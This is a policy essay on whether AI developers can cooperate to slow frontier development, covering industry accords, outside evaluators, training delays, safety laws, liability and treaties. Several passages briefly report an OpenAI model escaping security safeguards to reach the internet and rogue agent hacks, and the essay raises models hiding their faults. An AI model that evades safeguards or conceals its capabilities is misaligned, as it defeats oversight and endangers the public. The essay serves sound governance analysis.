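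If Google discovered that a training method was dangerous while acting alone, it would have to decide whether to stop, defend that decision to its customers, and answer for any harm. If it belonged to a pact that permitted the method, it could carry on and later say it had followed the industry's rule, and nobody in particular would be to blame if the rule was too loose. A pact may also make rivals less willing to expose each other, since a scandal at one member would embarrass the rest. Responsible Care, the chemical industry's programme, had a similar weakness, because members shared its good reputation whether or not they polluted less.

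However, individual accountability works only if a court can trace the harm and the company can pay for it. A company worth a trillion dollars cannot pay for ten trillion dollars of damage, or compensate the people a disaster kills. Each company would still lose business by being more careful than its rivals. The plaintiffs leave that problem to the government, whose president had just called the danger a hoax. Their argument is a strong reason to have someone outside the industry set or approve the limits, but a weaker reason to think that companies acting separately will be careful enough.

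The subscribers also have to prove that an agreement existed. Musk, Altman and Hassabis publicly agreed with an essay, but none promised a date or a limit. Lehane's remark about several weeks of joint work may help the subscribers, although he was describing talks about safety. OpenAI was still proposing common limits in late November, which helps the companies because it suggests the four had not already agreed on them. Competitors can break the law by making an agreement they never carry out, but subscribers would struggle to show that such an agreement had cost them anything.

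The case has not yet settled these questions, and the November ruling on SpaceXAI that Mathur-Ashton reported did not determine whether there was a pact. Whoever wins, a lawsuit over a few public posts gives executives a reason to say less the next time a rival proposes restraint.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, Trump's preferred term for artificial intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia. They promised to monitor their models for dangerous abilities during training and after release, and to prevent the models from breaking into other systems. An internal team and then an outside auditor would check that these controls worked, and both would report to a committee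 of independent directors.

The promises are sensible, and they bring in Meta and xAI, which had lagged on safety. If the most reckless competitor limits how careful the rest can be, as in Polborn's model, recruiting Meta and xAI matters more than another promise from Anthropic. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, which gives rivals a chance to talk to each other with the president's approval.

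But the Accord sets no limit on how capable models may become or how fast they may advance. Trump called it "morally binding", but it creates no legal duties. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, it neither appoints a common auditor nor prescribes a testing method, so two companies could both pass their audits while meeting quite different standards. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reported that Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The leading companies signed the Accord two and a half weeks after agreeing that they should slow down.

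### Restraint outside the United States

Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. They promised to share warnings about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) that the call sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States and China did not sign the Paris Call, and neither did Google and Meta, which had signed the White House Accord.

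Meanwhile, in October, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro after removing material about cyberattacks from its training data, though no agreement required it to. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the improvement, and the new model was still far better at hacking than the old one.

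This kind of restraint suits Moonshot's business. The company later published the model's weights, and anyone with them can remove safeguards added late in development. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data is harder to undo, though a determined user could put some of it back with further training. Moonshot's decision is evidence against the idea that Chinese companies will pursue every capability they can, but it doesn't show that they would agree to slow down.

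### Outside evaluators at Anthropic

On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had given six people from the non-profit METR laptops, office space and access to internal systems. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) describes the terms. Staff may talk to the six as they would to colleagues who work on the same risks. Anthropic cannot stop METR from publishing its findings, but it can require METR to redact information in a few narrow categories agreed beforehand. METR may then say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified.

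This is most of what Amodei had promised in September, but the evaluators cannot see customer data, legally protected documents or the architecture of the models, meaning how Anthropic builds them. The first two exclusions are easy to defend, but the third could matter if a new design made a model's reasoning harder to monitor. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* adds that Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, because they feared for their trade secrets. Anthropic became more open as the talks went on.

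Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a non-profit that reviews biological risks, does narrower work for Anthropic and needs the company's approval to publish. OpenAI also promised employee-like access. By 3 December, thezvi had concluded in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies were giving evaluators access, but not everything that "employee-like" implied.

Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors governments station inside large banks. Jacob Krell, a security specialist quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, objects that large banks get whole teams of examiners and that six people cannot audit a frontier developer. Bank supervisors can also order changes, while METR can only publish. The nuclear industry's inspectors were effective partly because they were backed by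 a regulator that could close plants.

The companies also choose their evaluators, which raises doubts about the evaluators' independence. METR says it takes no money from AI companies, but The American Conservative points out that some of its funding comes from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. The magazine also reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture, another of its evaluators, $1 billion over five years.

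After reviewing Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff, METR estimated in November that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. It attributed much of the speedup to help from AI. METR published this finding even though Anthropic might have preferred to leave it out of a campaign for pacing.

### A share sale and the November announcements

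Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November after a sale that raised $81 billion, the largest initial public offering on record. Three days later Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that all developers agree to limits they would not cross until they could understand and monitor their models better. Altman backed him. Unlike Amodei's essay, the proposal included a way to measure progress, which a pact would need so that its members could check compliance, as Törbel's herdsmen did by counting cows.

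Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. A model with a perplexity of 2 is as unsure, on average, as someone choosing between two equally likely options. OpenAI published the logarithm of perplexity for its models, about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.5. Pachocki expects new abilities to appear when the logarithm is between 0.68 and 0.70, a perplexity of about 2, though he does not know what they will be.

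A limit on perplexity would have gaps. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) explains that OpenAI measured it on its own private code, so outsiders cannot repeat the test, and other developers use different data. Later training can also make a model more capable without changing the number, so a company could keep advancing within the limit. Pachocki acknowledged most of these problems. Rosario's *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development* (2026) reports that he named no first limit or starting date. Publishing the figures gave competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stood, which was a real but modest disadvantage for the company. According to Infobae's *OpenAI propuso que las grandes empresas de IA acuerden límites comunes* (2026), no other company had publicly responded by the following day.

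On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed its next model's pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. The delay was at least six weeks, from November to January at the earliest. He said that no incident had prompted it. The company wanted to protect its weights better and to improve alignment, meaning how reliably a model does what its developers intend. Smaller research projects continued. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and was moving more than 100 others.

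Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier before using that model in research to make later ones more capable. It may still use the model for safety and security research during the wait. Amodei wants the law to require every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days. The difference between the two periods roughly indicates how much restraint he thinks Anthropic can exercise alone.

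The same day, OpenAI published its own essay, *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposes limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence, with new safeguards before each step. The essay also describes a second pause. In September an internal model had got round security safeguards to reach the internet, and Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that OpenAI responded by delaying training of its most powerful models. According to Business Standard, OpenAI said the delay put it at a competitive disadvantage, and it wants common standards so that careful companies do not fall behind. Exame, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that OpenAI also dropped the release of Astra's successor that month after it did worse in safety tests.

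*Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post by Tech Trenches, asks how anyone outside Anthropic could know that it had delayed anything, since only the company knew the original date. The post partly answers this by noting that Anthropic had already told investors, in the share-sale prospectus it filed on 26 October, that it would delay pre-training a new model by more than a month. A false statement there could have brought legal penalties. Selling shares gave Anthropic more investors to satisfy, but it also forced the company to put its restraint in writing. The prospectus also shows that the delay was already public before 30 November.

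Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced the six-week delay, according to WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. This is poor evidence that markets reward caution, because a major stock index was adding Anthropic that day and funds that track the index had to buy the shares. The rise does suggest that investors thought the delay would do little harm.

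### What the companies gave up

| Step in 2026 | Who took it | What outsiders could check | Cost to those who took it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's pause, August | OpenAI alone | Mainly its own account | Two weeks of some training, with the largest runs on hold for longer |
| Endorsements, 12 September | Four leaders, one after another | No commitment to check | A lawsuit |
| OpenAI's pause, September | OpenAI alone | Its own account and press reports | Lost ground, by its own account |
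| White House Accord, 29 September | Six companies together | Reports by auditors, with no common standard | Small |
| Access for METR, 15 October | Anthropic alone, with a similar promise from OpenAI | METR's published findings | Some risk to trade secrets |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without cyberattack material, October | Moonshot alone | Tests of the published model | 9.5 points on a hacking test |
| Paris Call, 9 November | Ten companies and six countries together | Outside tests "where appropriate" | Small |
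| Pre-training delay, 30 November | Anthropic alone | The prospectus and, in principle, METR | At least six weeks |
| 14-day wait, 30 November | Anthropic alone | In principle, METR | Up to two weeks of some research on each new model |

The companies' joint steps required little sacrifice, and they took the more demanding steps individually. The legal barrier partly explains this, since a joint promise to delay was the one most likely to end in court. But the law did not stop them from agreeing on a common test or auditor, and they had not done that either. A joint text also has to be acceptable to its least willing signer, which tends to eliminate demanding commitments.

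The unilateral steps show that companies have more freedom to hold back than the July statement implied. OpenAI paused twice and remained one of the leaders, and Anthropic raised $81 billion after telling investors about its delay. Anthropic had given up more earlier in the year, when it held back its Mythos model from February to June. Amodei later wrote that the company had probably lost a significant part of its several-month lead as a result.

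However, the delays are small compared with the recent acceleration. A company that works twice as fast as last year but stops completely for six weeks still does about 77% more work over the year, and Anthropic is not stopping completely. Six weeks is a large part of a lead of two or three months, so he may be right that the delay hurts. Together, these points suggest that a single company can do little to slow the whole field.

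The companies also held back mostly when the danger threatened the companies themselves. OpenAI paused after its own models broke out, and Anthropic wants to stop thieves from copying the weights that its business depends on. Nuclear operators and chemical companies likewise did best at preventing the accidents that would have hurt them. No delay so far has involved a model that a company believes is safe for itself but dangerous for other people. In that case, competitive pressure and externalities would both favor going ahead.

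Anthropic says it will postpone the training run again if its safety work is not good enough by January. The company alone will decide what is good enough, but METR's staff should be able to say whether they agree.

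## Laws and institutions that could support cooperation

Anthropic is delaying its next model, but its competitors can still train theirs. In the essay announcing the delay, Amodei therefore proposed a law that would put every frontier developer under similar limits. thezvi quotes his view that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". Governments could also make companies pay for more of the harm they cause, license private inspectors, or negotiate limits with other countries.

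### Rules that bind competitors too

A law can help rivals cooperate even when they do not trust each other. In the worked example of two racing firms, when a disaster would cost each firm 400, a firm is careful only if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to be careful too. Regular inspections of both firms could give it that confidence without changing anyone's motives. When a disaster costs only 200, trust is not enough, because speeding up gains a firm 10 against a careful rival and 20 against a fast one. A fine above 20 would make being careful the better choice in both cases if inspectors always caught the offender. If they caught one offender in four, the fine would have to exceed 80, compared with a prize of 100 for winning.

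A statute also gets round the legal barrier, because companies that obey the same law have not made an agreement with each other.

Amodei wants his law to cover only frontier developers. Mynavi News and Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* set out its five principles:

1. Companies assess the risks of a frontier model whenever they start to train it or use it internally, as well as before release, and they report serious incidents.
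2. Government agencies, or private organisations that they license, test and audit the models. Regulators can block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk is unacceptable.
3. Every frontier developer gives independent evaluators access similar to an employee's.
4. A company waits 60 to 90 days before it uses a much more capable model to improve later ones, though safety work may go on. A qualified agency can extend the wait.
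5. Regulators can stop the training or release of a model that passes a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety and security.

The waiting period addresses competitive pressure most directly. A company whose new model speeds up its research can turn a small lead into a large one, so it has reason to use the model immediately. If everyone has to wait, nobody falls behind by studying a model first. But the law would have to define "much more capable" carefully, or a company could avoid waiting by training a series of slightly better models. Diario TI notes that the essay also gives no values for the capability thresholds. thezvi supports the risk assessments but doubts that anyone could specify a report that xAI or Meta would find hard to game.

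American states have written laws that cover much of the first principle but little of the rest. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. According to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?*, much of this codifies what the big companies already claimed to do, which puts those companies under the same rules. New York's RAISE Act is similar. Illinois' SB 315 goes further by adding independent audits from the start of 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*.

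The European Union's AI Act covers developers anywhere in the world who offer general-purpose models in Europe. A voluntary Code of Practice describes how they can comply. Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta did not sign, but the Act still applies to both.

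| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | Depends on severity |
| Independent checks | Optional | Optional | The Code asks for them, with exceptions |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
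| Power to order changes to a model | No | No | Yes |

The EU's powers are by far the strongest. Its AI Office can demand documents, run its own evaluations and order corrections, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that in late August the office sent developers its first formal requests for information, some about security and outside evaluation. By contrast, California's largest fine is about one eighty-thousandth of the money Anthropic raised in its share sale.

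California's AI safety law, SB 53, also did not cover the summer's break-in by OpenAI's agents (Pho, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, 2026). The law counts a loss of control as a reportable incident only if somebody is killed or hurt (National Law Review, *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks*, 2026), which is likely why it did not apply. The state's attorney general had to investigate under other laws and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September (California Department of Justice, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026).

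Congress had passed nothing comparable by the start of December. The main bill, the FRONTIER Act, would let the commerce secretary suspend work on a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the bill's Democratic sponsor was rewriting it after her party won both houses in November. The new version would override only weaker state laws and would add audits of recursive self-improvement.

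Any such law depends on officials who can keep up with the companies. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticised a proposal that would let developers release a model if the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's testing body, missed its deadline. An understaffed agency would approve models by default. This problem is serious, but having only about five frontier developers to inspect makes it more manageable. The law could also let an agency extend the deadline when it cannot finish in time, as in Amodei's waiting period.

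### Whether rules would drive out goodwill

The Haifa fine and the Colombian firewood quota both weakened restraint that people had shown without them. A safety law might weaken companies' restraint in the same way if managers who used to ask whether a model was safe start asking only whether it is legal.

In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), Jodi Short and Michael Toffel followed American industrial plants under the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003, some of which had committed to look for and report their own violations. Those that had committed were more likely to follow through if regulators heavily inspected them and their competitors, and if they had made the commitment without an explicit threat of punishment. Plants with poor records tended not to follow through.

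The plants chose whether to make the commitment, so some of the difference may come from the kind of plant that volunteers. Still, the result suggests a difference between routine inspection and explicit threats, which people often lump together as regulation. Routine inspection seems to support voluntary effort, perhaps because it assures a careful company that its competitors face the same scrutiny. An explicit threat seems to lead companies to make promises in order to end the threat. This fits Frey and Jegen's conclusion that intervention weakens motivation when people experience it as control.

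By this standard the White House Accord was badly designed. No government inspector checks the companies that signed it, and officials had recently delayed models from two of them, Anthropic and OpenAI. SB 53 comes closer to what Short and Toffel would recommend. As Ziosi (2026) describes in *Trust but Verify*, it leaves companies to design their own safety practices and has public bodies verify their claims.

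Early signs from California are mixed. thezvi points out that Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework for SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy alongside it. The law did not displace the voluntary policy, but the company does not treat the framework it wrote for the law as its real one. A federal law that set a floor, as Amodei wants, would help because a company could still gain a reputation by doing more than the minimum.

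The worry that laws will crowd out voluntary pledges also matters less for AI now than it would have in 2023, because four of the leading companies have already weakened or dropped their pledges to pause.

### The case for keeping commitments voluntary

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, welcomed the Accord as a better tool than licensing. It argues that AI changes too quickly for detailed rules, whereas companies can update their own controls, and an outside auditor can find weak points before they cause harm. Companies choose their auditor, so no licensing office can hold up a release or favour its friends. Because the promises are public, the FTC could punish a company that breaks them, presumably for deceiving its customers. A court could also use the audits to judge whether a company had been reckless or just unlucky.

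Cato acknowledges gaps in the agreement. A new frontier developer that never signed would not be bound by it, and smaller companies had no say in rules that may eventually apply to them. Nobody has defined a "robust" control or said which penalties the government may impose. Cato thinks this vagueness gives the president dangerous latitude, since his officials have already used export controls against Anthropic's models.

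Another weakness is that enforcement punishes only companies that have promised something. If the FTC can fine a company for breaking a precise promise, the company's lawyers will recommend a vague one, and a competitor that promises nothing runs no risk of a fine. Anthropic showed how easily a company can move in that direction when it replaced its pledge to pause with a more conditional policy. Cato's objection to premature rules is stronger. Governments could partly meet it by requiring disclosure first. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from AEI, another free-market think tank, calls disclosure the right starting point for a technology that outpaces detailed rules.

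### Making developers pay for harm

Liability law counters competitive pressure by making carelessness more expensive. In the worked example, a firm that has to pay for enough of the harm it causes is careful whatever its rival does. Amodei wants companies to stay liable when they fail to take reasonable care, even if they obeyed every regulation. Legislators have been less supportive, and SB 53 lost its liability provisions before it passed, according to Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*.

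Liability law is limited because no company could pay for the worst disasters. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil proposed that courts add punitive damages to smaller accidents of the kind that could have become catastrophes. If a careless practice leads to one $2 trillion disaster for every thousand small accidents, adding $2 billion to the damages for each small accident would make the company face the full expected cost while it can still pay.

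Judges and juries would have to guess how often a small accident might have become a disaster, and they might guess badly. But ignoring the possible disasters treats their harm as zero, which is surely less accurate. A harder problem is that Weil's method works only after small accidents happen, and a model that hides its faults until it is powerful may not cause any.

Insurance would turn some of this future liability into an annual cost. If an insurer charged a careless developer $50 million a year and a careful one $10 million, the careful developer would save $40 million a year. CNAS's *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026) recommends that governments support such a market and settle in advance who is liable for what. Insurers have few past accidents from which to calculate premiums, and they have been wary. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that several, including AIG, had asked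 US regulators for permission to offer policies that exclude harm from AI.

The developers could instead own the insurer. In 1835 Zachariah Allen, a Rhode Island mill owner, asked for a lower premium because he had protected his mill against fire. His insurer refused, so he and other owners founded a mutual company that covered only well-protected mills and inspected them. A mutual insurer for AI would give each developer a financial reason to check the others, as nuclear operators do, and the inspectors would know the technology. It could also impose the graduated penalties that AI companies lack, by raising a careless member's premium slightly before resorting to expulsion.

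If five developers each put $20 billion into a mutual insurance fund, it would cover a $100 billion accident but only 1% of a $10 trillion one. The mutual could therefore make mid-sized accidents rarer, and perhaps the largest ones too if they share the same causes. If the law required developers to have cover, members might also shut out newcomers by refusing to insure them. A public supervisor would have to guarantee admission on fair terms, and probably offer cover itself where the mutual would not.

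### Private regulators that compete

In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Gillian Hadfield, a law and economics scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose that governments set the outcomes they want, such as a maximum rate of accidents, and license private regulators to achieve them. Every developer would have to buy the services of a licensed regulator, so none would be put at a competitive disadvantage by doing so. The regulators would compete to find cheaper and better ways of checking models, and the government would withdraw the licence of any that failed to achieve the outcomes.

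Developers may choose the most lenient regulator. Karpf compares outside evaluators without government backing to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed. The problem is worse in AI because there are few developers, and a regulator with only two clients can hardly risk losing one.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that auditors hired by the companies they inspect may report falsely, and that governments can reduce this problem. Industrial plants there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found that auditors reported 93% of plants as meeting the limit for particles in smoke, when only 41% did. For a random group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund and rechecked some of their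 readings. Those auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants cut their pollution.

In an evolutionary model, Paolo Bova, Alessandro Di Stefano and The Anh Han (2023) found that rewarding regulators only for catching unsafe companies works badly. Companies learn to behave safely when scrutiny is high, so the rewards become rare and regulators stop trying. Bova and his colleagues recommend that the government pay regulators by default and withhold payment from those that miss something they should have caught.

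The July version of the FRONTIER Act borrowed part of the idea. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office describes licensed private verifiers with access to the largest developers' unredacted records at any time. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the commerce secretary. Congress's auditors would report each year on whether the verifiers were still independent of the industry. But each developer would pick its own verifier, which is the arrangement that failed in Gujarat. The Institute for Security and Technology also thinks a government-run assessment could be faster than building a private market to serve about five companies. Competition among regulators may become more useful once there are more companies to regulate.

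### The charge of regulatory capture

Many critics think the companies want these laws for their own benefit. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries generally obtain regulation and shape it to suit themselves. A rule that costs every company $10 million a year takes 2% of revenue from a company that earns $500 million and 0.02% from one that earns $50 billion. Regulators also depend on the industry for expertise, and some hope to work in it later.

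In October 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and of damaging start-ups. Karpf, who comes from the other side of politics, believes that Amodei is sincere but objects that Amodei's proposals would all benefit Anthropic, which already does much of what it wants the law to require. He would rather have the government enforce existing law more aggressively. Brivael Le Pogam, a start-up founder quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), says that Amodei thinks hard about aligning AI but not at all about aligning the officials who could switch it off.

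Developers of open models, whose weights anyone can download, have the most to lose. A company that runs its own model can monitor users, block dangerous requests and withdraw the model, but nobody can recall weights that the public has copied. A rule that requires lasting safeguards above some level of capability would therefore effectively ban publishing weights above that level, and would remove cheap competitors to Anthropic and OpenAI. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, wrote in November 2025 that people were using dubious studies to get open models "regulated out of existence".

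Amodei answered in October 2025 that SB 53 exempts companies with less than $500 million in revenue, and that start-ups are among Anthropic's most important customers. The exemption protects small companies well, but it does less for a serious challenger, which passes the revenue threshold at about the time it begins to threaten the leaders.

The lobbying record is evidence against the simplest version of the charge, that big companies want heavy rules to keep others out. California's governor vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, after the industry objected, and legislators took mandatory audits out of both SB 53 and the RAISE Act. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* traces these changes and finds that only the more modest bills became law. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind SB 53, took the industry's opposition as a sign that his bill was "actually doing something", according to Broadband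 Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026).

Anthropic supported the three state laws, but its position on federal law has shifted. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed that a federal law override state laws on the safety functions it covered, and Diario TI, citing TechCrunch, reports that a draft bill from the company in October would have overridden state laws. A month later Amodei said that states should be free to go further. Charlie Bullock of the research organisation LawAI thinks that the company's lobbying aims at minimal oversight, whatever its essays say. So there is better evidence that the industry has captured AI law by weakening it than by making it burdensome. That is a reason for stricter rules and more independent regulators, and little reason to have no rules.

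A rule can also be good even if its supporters profit from it. The economist Bruce Yandle observed in 1983 that both Baptists and bootleggers supported laws closing liquor shops on Sundays. The test of such a law is whether it reduces drinking, whoever profits. The waiting period looks fairly innocent if it covers only models that advance the frontier, as Anthropic's own 14-day version does, because it then applies to the leaders and gives followers time to catch up. A ban on powerful open models looks more suspicious because it helps the companies that propose strict safeguards, but it also addresses a real danger, since nobody can recall weights once they are released. Legislators could reduce the suspicion by having officials set the thresholds from published tests and by letting open developers qualify in other ways, as Moonshot tried to do when it left material on cyberattacks out of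 its training data.

### Agreements between states

National laws do not end the race between countries. If each wait of 60 to 90 days delayed American progress by its full length, two to six waits would use up the lead of six to twelve months over China that Amodei estimates. The lead would actually shrink by less, because research with older models would continue and Chinese developers who learn from American models would also slow down a little. thezvi thinks Chinese companies are better at following the frontier than advancing it, which would leave more room for such waits.

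Export controls on computer chips can lengthen democratic countries' lead over China, giving them more time to be careful. Lau and colleagues report that in November the Commerce Department moved to stop Chinese developers from renting restricted chips in overseas data centres, and that leaders of both parties wanted tighter rules in the annual defence bill. Such controls also make China less willing to cooperate, though the United States could offer to relax them in return for inspections.

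Treaties have worked when countries could detect cheating or had something to lose by staying out. The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspection system, and the Soviet Union, which signed it in 1972, secretly built an enormous biological weapons programme. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, barred trade in those chemicals with countries that did not join. Members later paid for poorer countries to switch to substitutes. Every country eventually joined, and the affordable substitutes made this easier.

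AI falls somewhere between these cases. Satellites can find a huge data centre but cannot show what is being trained there, and developers who slow down have no cheap substitute for what they give up. Access to chips could give countries a reason to join an agreement, as access to trade did under the Montreal Protocol, for as long as a few friendly countries control the chip supply.

Governments need not wait for a treaty before regulating AI developers. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that starting at home may be better, although one of the group's earlier scenarios put an international agreement before serious domestic rules. A country that already inspects its own developers would know which inspections work, and could show a rival the results before asking for the same in return.
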